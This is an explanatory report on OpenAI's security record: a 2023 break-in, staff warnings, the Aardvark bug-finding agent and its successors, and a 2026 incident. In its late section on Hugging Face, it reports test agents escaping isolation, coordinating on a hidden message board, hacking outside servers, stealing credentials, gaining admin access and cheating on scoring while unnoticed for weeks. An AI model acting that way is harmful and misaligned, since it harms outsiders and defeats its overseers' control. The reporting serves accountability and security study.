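OpenAI publicly explained the ChatGPT data leak within four days, but it did not publicly disclose a break-in from around the same time. Early in 2023, a hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and copied details about its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The New York Times revealed the break-in on 4 July 2024, citing two anonymous sources. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted the article as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

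### What the hacker took

The two people said the hacker never reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its AI, which would hold the model weights. OpenAI also said the hacker had not accessed source code or customer data, according to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* (2024).

The hacker did get some of what OpenAI's researchers knew. Researchers' messages can be valuable even without any code. If a team tries ten ways of training a model and only one works, a message naming that one could save a rival months of failed experiments. Outsiders can't judge how much these messages gave away, because nobody has said publicly which discussions the hacker read. Nor has anyone said publicly how the hacker got in or how long the access lasted.

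### Why OpenAI told neither the public nor the FBI

OpenAI's executives told employees about the break-in at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023 and informed the board. They decided against a public announcement because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They also thought the hacker was acting privately and knew of no link to a foreign government, so they did not consider the break-in a national security matter. They did not tell the FBI or other law enforcement.

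OpenAI's reason for not telling the public about the intrusion is a common one. Breach-reporting laws mostly protect people whose personal data has leaked, and in this case OpenAI had lost its own secrets. The March leak was different because it exposed customers' payment details.

OpenAI's reason for not calling the FBI is weaker. The FBI also investigates private hackers, and it knows more about foreign governments' hacking than an AI company does, so it could have tested OpenAI's belief that the hacker worked alone. OpenAI has not published its evidence for that belief. Even a hacker with no ties to a government could have sold the material to one later.

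Knight was head of security at the time, and his department's main job was to keep intruders out, so the break-in counts against his programme more directly than the March leak does. It is to the programme's credit that the hacker did not get from the messaging systems to the research systems, although it isn't known whether the hacker tried.

The New York Times interviewed Knight for its article and quoted him on hiring and on the company's investment in security, but not on the break-in. It attributed the decision to keep quiet to unnamed "executives". There is no public record of whether Knight was one of them or what he advised.

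### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

Some employees worried that if a lone hacker could read the forum, China could too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI systems, argued in a memo to the board that OpenAI was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. He later said that the company's security could not protect key secrets if foreign agents infiltrated it.

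That argument does not depend on who the 2023 hacker was. A foreign intelligence service has more money and patience than an individual, and it can try to recruit an employee or get one of its own people hired. But a break-in at a staff forum is weak evidence of how well the weights were defended, since their defences were supposed to be much stronger. The New York Times gave only the memo's general conclusion, so it is hard to tell which defences Aschenbrenner thought were missing. The Times also did not report whether he mentioned Knight in the memo.

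OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in spring 2024. He said the company's stated reason was that he had leaked other information to outsiders, but he argued that the dismissal was politically motivated. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and "this did not lead to his separation". She disputed his description of OpenAI's security, particularly of the break-in, "which we addressed and shared with our board before he joined the company".

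The Star's shorter version of the article, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), leaves out her last remark, which matters for the order of events. Fortune (2024) wrote that the breach led Aschenbrenner to send the memo, whereas The New York Times wrote only that he sent it afterwards. If Bourgeois was right, Aschenbrenner was not at OpenAI during the break-in, and the directors already knew about it when they read his memo. He could still have been right about the company's defences.

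The public evidence does not settle why OpenAI fired him. OpenAI could have used a leak as a pretext if it resented his memo to the board, but he would also have a reason to blame the memo if he was fired for leaking. A similar dispute followed in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" after they accused it of putting corporate interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026).

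Knight told The New York Times, "We started investing in security years before ChatGPT." His hiring in 2020 supports that, but Aschenbrenner argued that the protection was not strong enough, not that OpenAI had started late.

People in the industry also disagreed about how much harm a theft would do. Daniela Amodei, president of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, told the newspaper in June 2024 that it would probably not be hugely harmful to society if someone else had her company's latest model, though it might help a malicious user later on. She was talking about the models of 2024, while Aschenbrenner also worried that a thief could use the secrets behind them to build better models later.

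### What five people told Reuters

On 3 November 2026, Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reported that staff had been complaining about internal security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, citing five people familiar with the matter. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room.

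They said employees had taken their concerns to OpenAI's top leaders and its board. Some employees concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. They thought the controls were so loose that outsiders, including foreign governments, could fairly easily learn sensitive details of the company's technology.

Much of the criticism was about OpenAI's monorepo, a single large store of code. Many technology companies use one so that engineers can find, reuse and correct one another's work without asking for access. The five people said anyone who could open OpenAI's could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their jobs, including sensitive ones. The code was dense and complicated, which may once have deterred some would-be thieves, but AI agents can now search through it.

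OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It also said the monorepo does not contain all of its code, the model weights or other critical details of its models, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a longer copy of the Reuters article. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a repository can contain no weights and still reveal a good deal about how a company trains its models. But they conflict over whether the projects in the monorepo were sensitive, which an outsider can't check.

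The five people also said OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on the code-hosting service GitHub and the workplace messaging service Slack. Some employees feared that a determined intruder could find crucial information there. OpenAI said it had restricted access to sensitive work. One of the five agreed, and this confirmation from a critic makes it the best-supported improvement in the Reuters investigation.

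The remaining complaint concerned the internal tools OpenAI uses to test its models. Three people told Reuters that researchers' changes to these tools did not always go through regular security reviews, according to Radar Digital, a technology news site. A hurried change to such a tool could create an opening for an attacker without anyone noticing. OpenAI responded that the tools now receive regular reviews, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). Because that response describes only current practice, the complaint could still have been accurate about earlier years.

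Spokesperson Elana Widmann responded to the broader charge that management had not acted by saying that OpenAI is one of the world's most targeted organisations and invests heavily in security. She said its recent actions showed the security programme "doing its job: identifying risks and responding decisively". Her reply does not address what leaders did when employees first warned them.

### How far the warnings reflect on Knight

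Reuters' account of these warnings does not mention Knight or his team, and neither do the summaries by Radar Digital and EconoTimes. The five people criticised management, and nobody has linked their complaints to his resignation.

The complaints overlap with his time at the company, and he was probably in charge of security for most of the period the five people described. Reuters gave no date for the earliest warnings, and some may be older than his department. He could have received the warnings and failed to act, or he could have been giving similar warnings to the same executives.

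The five people's accounts agree, which makes them better evidence than a single account, but the five may have talked to one another or share a grievance. Reuters also published their accounts just after an embarrassing incident, when old complaints are likely to look prescient. Reuters cited only people's accounts of these older warnings, while The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) described later warnings about model testing after its reporters had seen the employees' emails. Radar Digital pointed out that the accounts Reuters cited do not show that the weaknesses caused a leak or that every warning went unanswered.

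Will DePue, an OpenAI researcher who resigned in April 2026, made a related criticism under his own name. He wrote on X that competition was so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". His comment was a judgement about their incentives and is not evidence of a particular failure.

### The tighter controls of 2025

OpenAI began closing some of these gaps while Knight was still in charge. The overhaul that the Financial Times reported in July 2025 started in 2024, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, and OpenAI sped it up after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025.

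OpenAI introduced limits on sharing information that it called "information tenting". While the company was developing the model o1, code-named Strawberry, employees on the project could discuss it only with colleagues who also had clearance. OpenAI also kept internal systems offline unless someone had explicitly approved an internet connection, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*.

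SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that OpenAI also vetted staff more thoroughly. Futurism reported that the company had strengthened its cybersecurity team and the physical security at its data centres.

OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of using distillation to train that model, R1. DeepSeek had not commented on the accusation when The Decoder wrote about it. Tents and offline systems protect against hackers and disloyal employees, but they would do little against distillation, which needs only the access a customer has. The most likely connection between R1 and the security changes is that DeepSeek's success made OpenAI's secrets seem more valuable and its rivals more capable of using them. OpenAI told the Financial Times that the changes were not a response to any specific breach, according to City AM.

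In 2025, OpenAI dismissed some members of a team responsible for preventing software theft, according to Wccftech's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*. The company confirmed the changes and said it had to adapt to a wider range of threats as it grew. This may have been a reorganisation rather than a reduction in security efforts, given the reports that OpenAI was strengthening its security team that year.

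The tents also do not prove that OpenAI had dealt with the complaints about its code. The company may have put its most important projects into compartments while leaving much of its ordinary code in the monorepo, which would fit both the Financial Times' account of o1 and what the five people told Reuters.

### Openness, compartments and the limits of a security chief's power

Suppose an AI company has 1,000 researchers on 20 projects, with 50 on each. If everyone can read everything, a thief who steals one researcher's password gets the secrets of all 20 projects. If researchers can read only their own project's files, the thief gets the secrets of one project. A thief who wants a particular project also has 50 people to target instead of 1,000.

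In practice, compartments protect companies less than this, because executives and system administrators need access to many projects, and an intruder who takes over the messaging system itself may be able to read every channel. Without knowing how the 2023 hacker got in, nobody outside OpenAI can say whether compartments would have limited that theft.

They also slow research, because a researcher may spend weeks on a problem that another team has already solved. Employees can't raise concerns about a project they don't know exists. Reuters' sources said extra controls would take up engineers' time and slow the company's work. According to EconoTimes, Reuters also reported that relatively open research practices help AI companies recruit staff and encourage creative work.

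The recording device strengthened the case for compartmentalizing information. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) cites researchers who argued that AI companies need tighter control over what their employees can see.

A company can hire from everywhere and still limit what each new employee sees, and those limits matter more if it can't rule out that a few recruits are working for someone else. Federal and California law forbid OpenAI to reject people because of their nationality, and policy researchers have warned that excluding foreign talent could seriously slow American AI. Knight agreed that the company should recruit widely. "We need the best and brightest minds working on this technology," he told The New York Times, adding that this brought risks the company had to work out.

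A security chief can normally decide how employees log in, what software their laptops run and which activity counts as suspicious. Knight had more authority than most because he also ran IT. But splitting up a monorepo changes how every engineer works, and tents change which researchers may talk to each other, so both need the agreement of the executives in charge of engineering and research. The board's Safety and Security Committee recommended stricter separation of information in 2024, which suggests that the issue had gone beyond Knight's department.

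A security chief who wants a large number of engineers moved to security work needs the agreement of someone who controls their time. In August 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive in charge of product development, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure, one person told Reuters. OpenAI gave a similar figure publicly, saying that 25% of its product engineers had taken part in an earlier security drive.

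## Aardvark, the bug-finding agent he launched before leaving

Knight spent his last months at OpenAI working on Aardvark, a product mainly for other organisations, rather than on the company's own defences. On the podcast that StationLM transcribed, he described it as a senior security engineer who is always there, checking each change to the code.

Aardvark began as a research project around the end of 2024, when Knight was CISO. He started it with Dave Aitel, a software security veteran who had been working independently on security uses for language models. They tried it first on OpenAI's own code. OpenAI's developers asked for more findings, which Knight said a CISO can't take for granted. They liked that the tool explained each bug in terms of the code they had written, while an ordinary security ticket might only cite a catalogue number.

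Knight also wanted to help the volunteers who maintain open-source software. He cited XZ Utils, a compression library that a single developer maintained. In 2024 an impostor who had won that developer's trust slipped a back door into the library, and an engineer caught it only because a small delay annoyed him. Knight asked what chance such volunteers had against a foreign intelligence service. He did not say that Aardvark would have caught the back door.

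### One flaw, followed through four stages

OpenAI announced Aardvark on 30 October 2025 as a private beta for invited partners, running on GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, it reads code, then writes and runs tests, much as a human researcher would. It does not rely on fuzzing, which many older tools use to find bugs by feeding a program huge amounts of odd input until it crashes. With fuzzing, a person then has to work out which of perhaps thousands of crashes matter. Aardvark also does not rely on comparing the libraries a program uses with lists of known flaws, as other tools do.

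Suppose a clinic runs a website where patients see their test results, and a programmer adds a button for downloading a result as a PDF. The new code checks that the visitor has logged in, but not that the result belongs to that visitor. A patient who changes the result number in the web address from 5001 to 5002 can download a stranger's blood test results.

When the clinic first connected its code repository, Aardvark read all of it and wrote a threat model, a description of how the software works and what it has to protect. The threat model would include the rule that only a patient and the clinic's staff may see that patient's results. Aardvark also searched the repository's history for older flaws.

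The second stage begins when the programmer submits the code for the PDF button. Aardvark compares the change with the rest of the code and with the threat model. Every other page that displays results first calls a function that checks who owns them, but the new page doesn't. Aardvark reports this as a suspected flaw and explains it step by step next to the relevant lines.

Aardvark then tries to confirm the suspected flaw by running the software in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the real site. There it could create two fictional patients, log in as one and request the other's PDF, which would confirm the flaw if the file arrived.

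Finally, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, writes a patch that adds the missing ownership check, and Aardvark scans the patch too. Someone at the clinic then reads the finding and the patch and decides whether to accept them.

An early mistake can cause errors in later stages. If the threat model described the test results as public leaflets, Aardvark would have no reason to flag the missing check. The sandbox is meant to filter out false alarms, but an attempt to trigger a bug can also fail because the test was wrong or the sandbox lacked something the real site has.

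### What the launch figures show

OpenAI's main figure was 92% recall, the share of known flaws and flaws that testers had planted that Aardvark found in what the company called "golden" repositories. Recall can't be measured on ordinary code, because nobody knows how many flaws it contains.

Recall alone is little help in judging whether a tool is worth using, since a tool that flagged every line of code would have a recall of 100%. Suppose testers plant 100 flaws and two tools each find 92 of them, a recall of 92%. One tool also raises 8 false alarms, so 92 of its 100 reports are right. The other raises 908, so more than 90% of its 1,000 reports are wrong. If an engineer needs half an hour to check each report, the first tool creates 50 hours of work and the second creates 500, which is about three months of one person's time. In practice the engineers would probably stop reading the second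 tool's reports and miss the real flaws among them.

OpenAI did not publish the number of false alarms, name the repositories, or say how many flaws they contained and how many of those were planted. GPT-5's training data may have included descriptions of some of the known flaws, and planted flaws may be easier to spot than the mistakes programmers make by accident. OpenAI also published no comparison with human reviewers or rival tools on the same code, so 92% could be a large improvement or a small one.

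The ten CVE identifiers from open-source projects are better evidence in one respect, because they concern real flaws in software that OpenAI doesn't control. But they cover only successes, with no total number of attempts to compare them to. OpenAI said it had disclosed "numerous" vulnerabilities but didn't say how many reports the maintainers had rejected.

On the podcast, Knight singled out a memory corruption bug in OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote computers. This kind of bug can make a program damage data in its own memory, which in the worst case lets an attacker take over the machine. Researchers have been examining OpenSSH for decades, so a new bug there was unlikely to be easy to find. Knight said that the bug had received a CVE identifier and that the OpenSSH team had patched it.

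Knight didn't give the bug's identifier or say how dangerous it was. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that it had reported critical vulnerabilities to several projects, including OpenSSH, but none of the sixteen identifiers it listed as examples is for OpenSSH. The bug is very likely real, since Knight was talking about a public project whose developers could have contradicted him. Its severity is unclear, because some memory bugs in OpenSSH are harmless. *OpenSSH 10.5 released* (Miller, 2026) lists a few that nobody could reach outside a test.

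### From Aardvark to Codex Security

Knight gave "With Aardvark launched" as his reason for leaving when he did, but only invited partners could use the agent then. OpenAI released it more widely on 6 March 2026, less than six weeks after his note. It built the agent into Codex, renamed it Codex Security and offered it to paying ChatGPT customers, with a month's free use. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases AI Agent Security Tool for Research Preview* (2026) suggested that it could reduce demand for older security companies' products.

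The new announcement, OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*, gave more detail on false alarms. It said their rate had fallen by more than 50% across all repositories during the beta, and the rate at which the tool exaggerated a flaw's severity had fallen by more than 90%. These are real improvements if the figures are right, but OpenAI again left out the starting rates. In the example above, halving the false alarm rate would reduce the share of wrong reports from 8% to 4% for the first tool, but would still leave about 45% of the second tool's reports wrong.

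In the 30 days before the release, Codex Security scanned more than 1.2 million commits (individual changes to code) for outside testers. It reported 792 critical findings and 10,561 high-severity ones, together roughly one for every hundred commits. Critical findings appeared in under 0.1% of commits, which OpenAI presented as a sign that the tool kept noise down. The low rate meant reviewers had fewer findings to read, but it doesn't measure how many of those findings were correct.

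OpenAI also said that, early on, Aardvark had found a critical flaw in how the company's own systems kept different customers apart, and that its security team patched the flaw within hours. The ChatGPT leak of March 2023 involved the same kind of failure, although the cause may have been quite different.

Codex Security scanned over 30 million commits in more than 30,000 codebases between March and 22 June, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026). That is about seven times the monthly rate of the beta. Users had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and the system had automatically judged over 500,000 to be fixed. The smaller number is safer to rely on because a person made each judgment. A flaw can seem to disappear when a programmer only moves or rewrites the code around it, and OpenAI did not explain how the automatic check dealt with that.

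### Who ran the work after January

OpenAI has not publicly named a successor to Knight, who left in January 2026. The March announcement, the obvious place to introduce a new head, mentions no one. Someone was clearly in charge, since the company renamed the product, widened its release and started a larger programme around it within four months.

Aitel is the person most likely to have provided continuity. He started the project with Knight, and OpenAI listed him among the eight contributors to Aardvark's launch. He also spoke for it publicly in *OpenAI’s Dave Aitel talks Aardvark, economics of bug-hunting with LLMs* (2025), a Three Buddy Problem podcast episode published the day after the launch. But he appeared there as a member of the technical staff, and there is no evidence that he got Knight's job. Since Aardvark was moving into Codex, Codex's managers may have taken on some of the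 responsibility.

The gap ended in June, when Michael Aiello and Clint Gibler arrived to lead OpenAI's cyber products. They are the closest Knight has to successors on the product side, and neither was among the contributors to the original launch. The June announcement refers readers to "Clint and Dan" for more about its work with open-source projects. "Clint" is presumably Gibler, which would mean he was representing the programme within weeks of joining.

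A gap of about five months is equally consistent with an unhurried search and with a departure that caught the company unprepared. OpenAI kept releasing new versions during that time, so the product evidently did not depend on Knight being there.

### Daybreak and the cybersecurity business

Codex Security became part of Daybreak, a programme OpenAI launched on 11 May 2026. Daybreak combines the company's models, its security agent and outside security firms. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s Daybreak Uses Codex Security to Hunt Software Vulnerabilities*, described it as a more direct challenge to Anthropic. OpenAI's other competitors included Ari Herbert-Voss's RunSybil.

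In August OpenAI divided access to Daybreak's models into two tiers. Approved defenders in the Blue tier use OpenAI's general models with fewer of the filters that block security work. The Red tier adds models trained specifically to find and exploit flaws. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test using requests that a model would normally refuse, such as getting around a login or chaining several flaws into an attack. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the new Red model, completed 95% of them, compared with 1.5% for the general model it was based on.

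This went well beyond the Aardvark of 2025, which tried to trigger a flaw only to confirm it and then offered a patch. Professional testers need working attacks to test defences, but criminals would like the same help. OpenAI acknowledged the risk of misuse and restricts access through identity checks, monitoring and legal undertakings. Shao (2026) reported in November, in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, that OpenAI at first gave its next security model, GPT-6 Cyber, to only a small number of approved customers.

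Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, became the public face of this business. *OpenAI is hosting 300 security leaders at its HQ on Thursday* (Sabin, 2026) reports that he was due to speak at the event, on 3 September. On the same day OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for defenders with small budgets, such as water utilities and community banks. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were already using the programme. The $1 billion is largely a discount on OpenAI's own products, so it will cost the company less than giving the same amount in cash, and it may bring in customers who pay later.

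The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* begins with an August phone call in which Brockman told Denise Dresser, who had been chief revenue officer for eight months, that her time at the company was ending. The title of a second article in The Information, *OpenAI’s Roadmap To Making Cyber Bigger Than Coding Remains Blurry*, suggests the scale of the ambition. Coding tools are among the main things businesses buy from AI companies, so overtaking them would make security a central part of OpenAI.

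In December 2026 Brockman announced plans for a service that would look for flaws in finished software, such as the code inside an internet router, without needing the source code. Aardvark worked from source code, which the owner of a device usually doesn't have. Brockman said that GPT-6.2 Cyber had broken into his travel router within hours and then repaired it. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI is launching a 'binary scanning service' to help businesses* that he gave no price or launch date, and wrote that security products could become an important source of revenue before a possible stock-market listing in 2027.

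Knight said in his farewell note that he expected the product to grow under new leadership, and it did. Its revenue is not public.

### Finding flaws now outruns fixing them

In the December 2025 podcast, Joel de la Garza raised a standard objection with Knight, that an AI that can search for flaws all day should help attackers more, because an attacker can fail 99 times and needs to succeed only once. Knight replied that defenders can run the same search as often as they like, and that an intruder who gets in may soon be thrown out. His reply addresses finding flaws, but defenders also have to get them repaired, while attackers can use them at once.

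When OpenAI expanded Daybreak in June 2026, it wrote, "The bottleneck is now patching vulnerabilities." The most detailed public figures come from its rival Anthropic, which keeps a running count of the flaws its Claude models have found in open-source software, many of them under Project Glasswing, which began in April (Anthropic, 2026).

| Anthropic's count on 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
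| Possible flaws found by its models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, and fewer than 2% of everything the models had found. Some of this is delay, because patches take time to write and test and the reports keep coming. The count of 629 patches may also be too high. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). The ledger had gained 15 fixes since September, while the total number of findings had grown by nearly 12,000. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had noticed a similar mismatch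 in September and suspected that nobody was checking the ledger carefully.

Human review is the main constraint. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that the company is still limited by how many findings it can check by hand. Maintainers then have to check the findings again, and they often disagree. Garrity found that, among flaws both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high in severity, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanner were not vulnerabilities. So even a bug that outside experts have confirmed may not be worth a volunteer maintainer's time.

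Aardvark addressed part of this problem by delivering a patch with each finding, but that saves time only if the patch works. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet gave one OpenAI model and one Anthropic model six serious and complicated flaws to repair. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and changed nothing else by mistake. Both models had a low success rate. They often closed some routes and left others open, or added a check that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. In the clinic's case, a partial patch might protect the PDF button but leave the same hole in a button that emails the result.

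The three researchers, who work for the password company 1Password, chose hard cases, and both companies have released stronger models since. They also did not test Codex Security, which scans its own patches and has more information about a customer's code. But their results are a good reason to keep the human review at the end of Aardvark's four stages, and that review limits the speed of the whole process.

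OpenAI's record on repairs may be better than Anthropic's because many of its users are companies scanning their own code, which their programmers can change without asking anyone. The 70,000 fixes that people had marked by June fit that explanation, although OpenAI did not give the total number of findings. OpenAI faces the same backlog with other people's software. In August it reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found more than 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system, any of which could give an attacker greater control of a machine, and that it was still working with others to disclose and repair them.

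Patch the Planet, the part of Daybreak for open-source projects, is meant to shorten that queue. It pays security researchers to check findings and patches before a maintainer sees them. More than 30 projects had signed up by June. A first five-day sprint turned up hundreds of issues to review, and the projects accepted dozens of patches.

Miller wrote in August 2026 that OpenSSH's developers were getting a large number of security reports from AI tools, and that they welcomed them even though many described no realistic danger. The developers had also seen several cases in which an AI tool found a security bug and a different researcher later found it independently. They concluded that attackers could probably find the same bugs, so they began releasing fixes more often instead of saving them for the next planned version.

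## OpenAI's security record after he left

AI agents that find security flaws for defenders can also use those flaws to break in. In July 2026, less than six months after Knight's farewell note, some of OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and more security problems came to light in the autumn. If his departure did any harm, it should show in OpenAI's security record after he left.

### Who protected the company in 2026

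Dane Stuckey was still CISO in late September 2026, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times investigation. Employees told the newspaper that Stuckey and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made most of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved.

Brockman was also responsible for much of what the company sells. He had taken over the work of Fidji Simo, the head of applications, when she stepped down in July, according to TNW's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*. A CISO who wanted to delay a product might therefore have to persuade the executive responsible for it.

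OpenAI hired several senior people during the year, though not all of them to defend the company itself. Clint Gibler, who joined in June to help lead the security products, wrote in his newsletter, tl;dr sec, that he hoped to "work for the security industry, at OpenAI". Thomas Dullien, a security researcher known for reverse-engineering software, joined in August. On 2 November, OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, a former US Secretary of the Army, to a new post advising on national and cyber security. He works with senior leaders and allied governments and does not run the company's defences.

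### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tests to measure how well several of its models could hack. Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, had no part in them. One of the tests, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, in each of which an agent (a single running copy of a model) has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards because the tests can't measure the hacking ability of a model that refuses to hack. It relied instead on keeping the agents away from the internet and, in most cases, from one another.

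The agents got around both restrictions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents working on separate tasks left messages for one another on the company's internal systems and found ways to access the internet. They broke into dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data and login credentials. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

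OpenAI first said the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model. In August it attributed most of the activity to the more capable model, which it now described as a research model for internal use only.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, another research group, and reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. In a letter to Altman, Representative Greg Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, pointed out that the investigators had six days of supervised access, could not see all of the models' output, and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. The first unauthorised messages date from May, and the agents reached OpenAI's own cluster after 13 July, so METR's figures may not cover the whole episode.

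The attack did not improve the agents' scores. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Most of the agents had already obtained the hidden text by cheating. But some had read in a public description of the test that a solution counted only if it used the intended flaw, so they kept looking for more information about the scoring. OpenAI's own version of the test did not check which flaw an agent had used.

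OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. One first reached the internet on 26 May, and an internal team noticed some of the messages and forbidden internet use in late May. Casar also cites a security alert on 27 June. By 4 July the agents were so active that an internal service failed. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed one route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, incidentally erasing the message board. The tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

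Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion on 16 July. On 19 July, an alert from OpenAI's monitoring exposed the agents, 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and disclosed its part the next day.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said it had not affected customers' data. It admitted that the leaders of the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its importance, even though another team had seen signs of it in May. Although it is hard to blame the staff for not foreseeing that hundreds of agents would cooperate, this missed clue is the most damaging part of the account for the security department.

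The incident involved both a safety failure, because the agents decided to attack an outsider's computers, and a security failure, because OpenAI did not keep them in or notice for weeks that they were out. Only the security failure would have been the responsibility of the department Knight built. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write that AI safety researchers have largely treated such incidents as a crisis of alignment, meaning the effort to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. They argue for a middle ground between the AI safety and cybersecurity communities.

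### Warnings from staff and outside researchers

On 29 September, The New York Times reported that two employees had warned top executives "months before" the attack. In emails the newspaper saw, they worried that OpenAI was not properly securing its newest models or monitoring them during tests. Executives answered that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The emails are good evidence that the employees gave the warning, but the claim that the company added no new security measures afterwards rests on their word.

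The newspaper's dating is too vague to show whether the emails were sent before or after Knight left, about five and a half months before the agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The phrase "months before" would fit emails from February to May well, after he had left, but it would also fit emails from December or January. Even if he was still at OpenAI, he was working on products and Stuckey was CISO, so handling the warnings would not ordinarily have been Knight's responsibility.

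OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company takes every report and concern seriously, has internal channels for raising them, and acts immediately on flaws that outside researchers submit. He also conceded that OpenAI needed to improve faster, and said it had slowed some of its AI development. In 杨's summary of the statement, Pusateri did not dispute the emails.

Two groups of outside researchers gave a different account of how OpenAI handles reports. On 25 July, less than a week after OpenAI discovered what its agents had been doing, researchers from the security company Hacktron got into several employees' ChatGPT accounts by combining a flaw in outside software behind OpenAI's user forum with a mistake in the company's single sign-on, which lets one login work for several services. In *Hacking OpenAI*, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026) explain that they wanted to prove what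 they could reach without reading anything sensitive, so they used an employee's account to submit a proposed change, number 1,186,742, to OpenAI's monorepo, its shared code repository.

The researchers showed that a single employee's account was enough to reach the monorepo, which supports part of what five people later told Reuters about it. The researchers did not show how much of the code they could have read.

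OpenAI at first objected to Hacktron's methods, according to 杨. Stuckey wrote in a shared Slack channel that it was regrettable that the researchers had gone so far to demonstrate the flaw. He had some reason to be annoyed, since they had broken into real employees' accounts, which many bug bounty schemes forbid. But a milder demonstration might not have shown how serious the problem was. Stuckey later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. Its advertised maximum was $100,000.

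Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security and privacy nonprofit, complained about how OpenAI handled a flaw he reported through its official bounty scheme in September. The flaw would let an attacker who had already broken into a computer read its owner's ChatGPT history and secretly control their browser sessions. Wardle heard nothing until he contacted Stuckey and other people he knew at OpenAI. Engineers then began work on the flaw, and the company fixed it and paid $500.

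Under Knight, the security team used language models to sort bug bounty submissions, partly because so many were spam. Nobody has said whether a model contributed to the delay to Wardle's report. A researcher without Wardle's contacts might have waited much longer.

### Congress and the preparedness team

OpenAI paused some aspects of AI training for two weeks after the attack, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. House Homeland Security Democrats (2026) had already requested a briefing on 31 July, concerned that OpenAI "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time".

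Casar sent his first letter on 10 August. OpenAI replied on 31 August, and two days later he called the reply insufficient. He wrote that the company had not released its logs and had pointed him to its own blog post and other published reports. He repeated his questions and asked for full answers by 15 September. He wanted to know how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission, and whether, as reported, someone had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests. OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied that report. He also asked how OpenAI had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework before the tests began.

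OpenAI's preparedness team was the team most closely associated with that framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI denied this on 18 August: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

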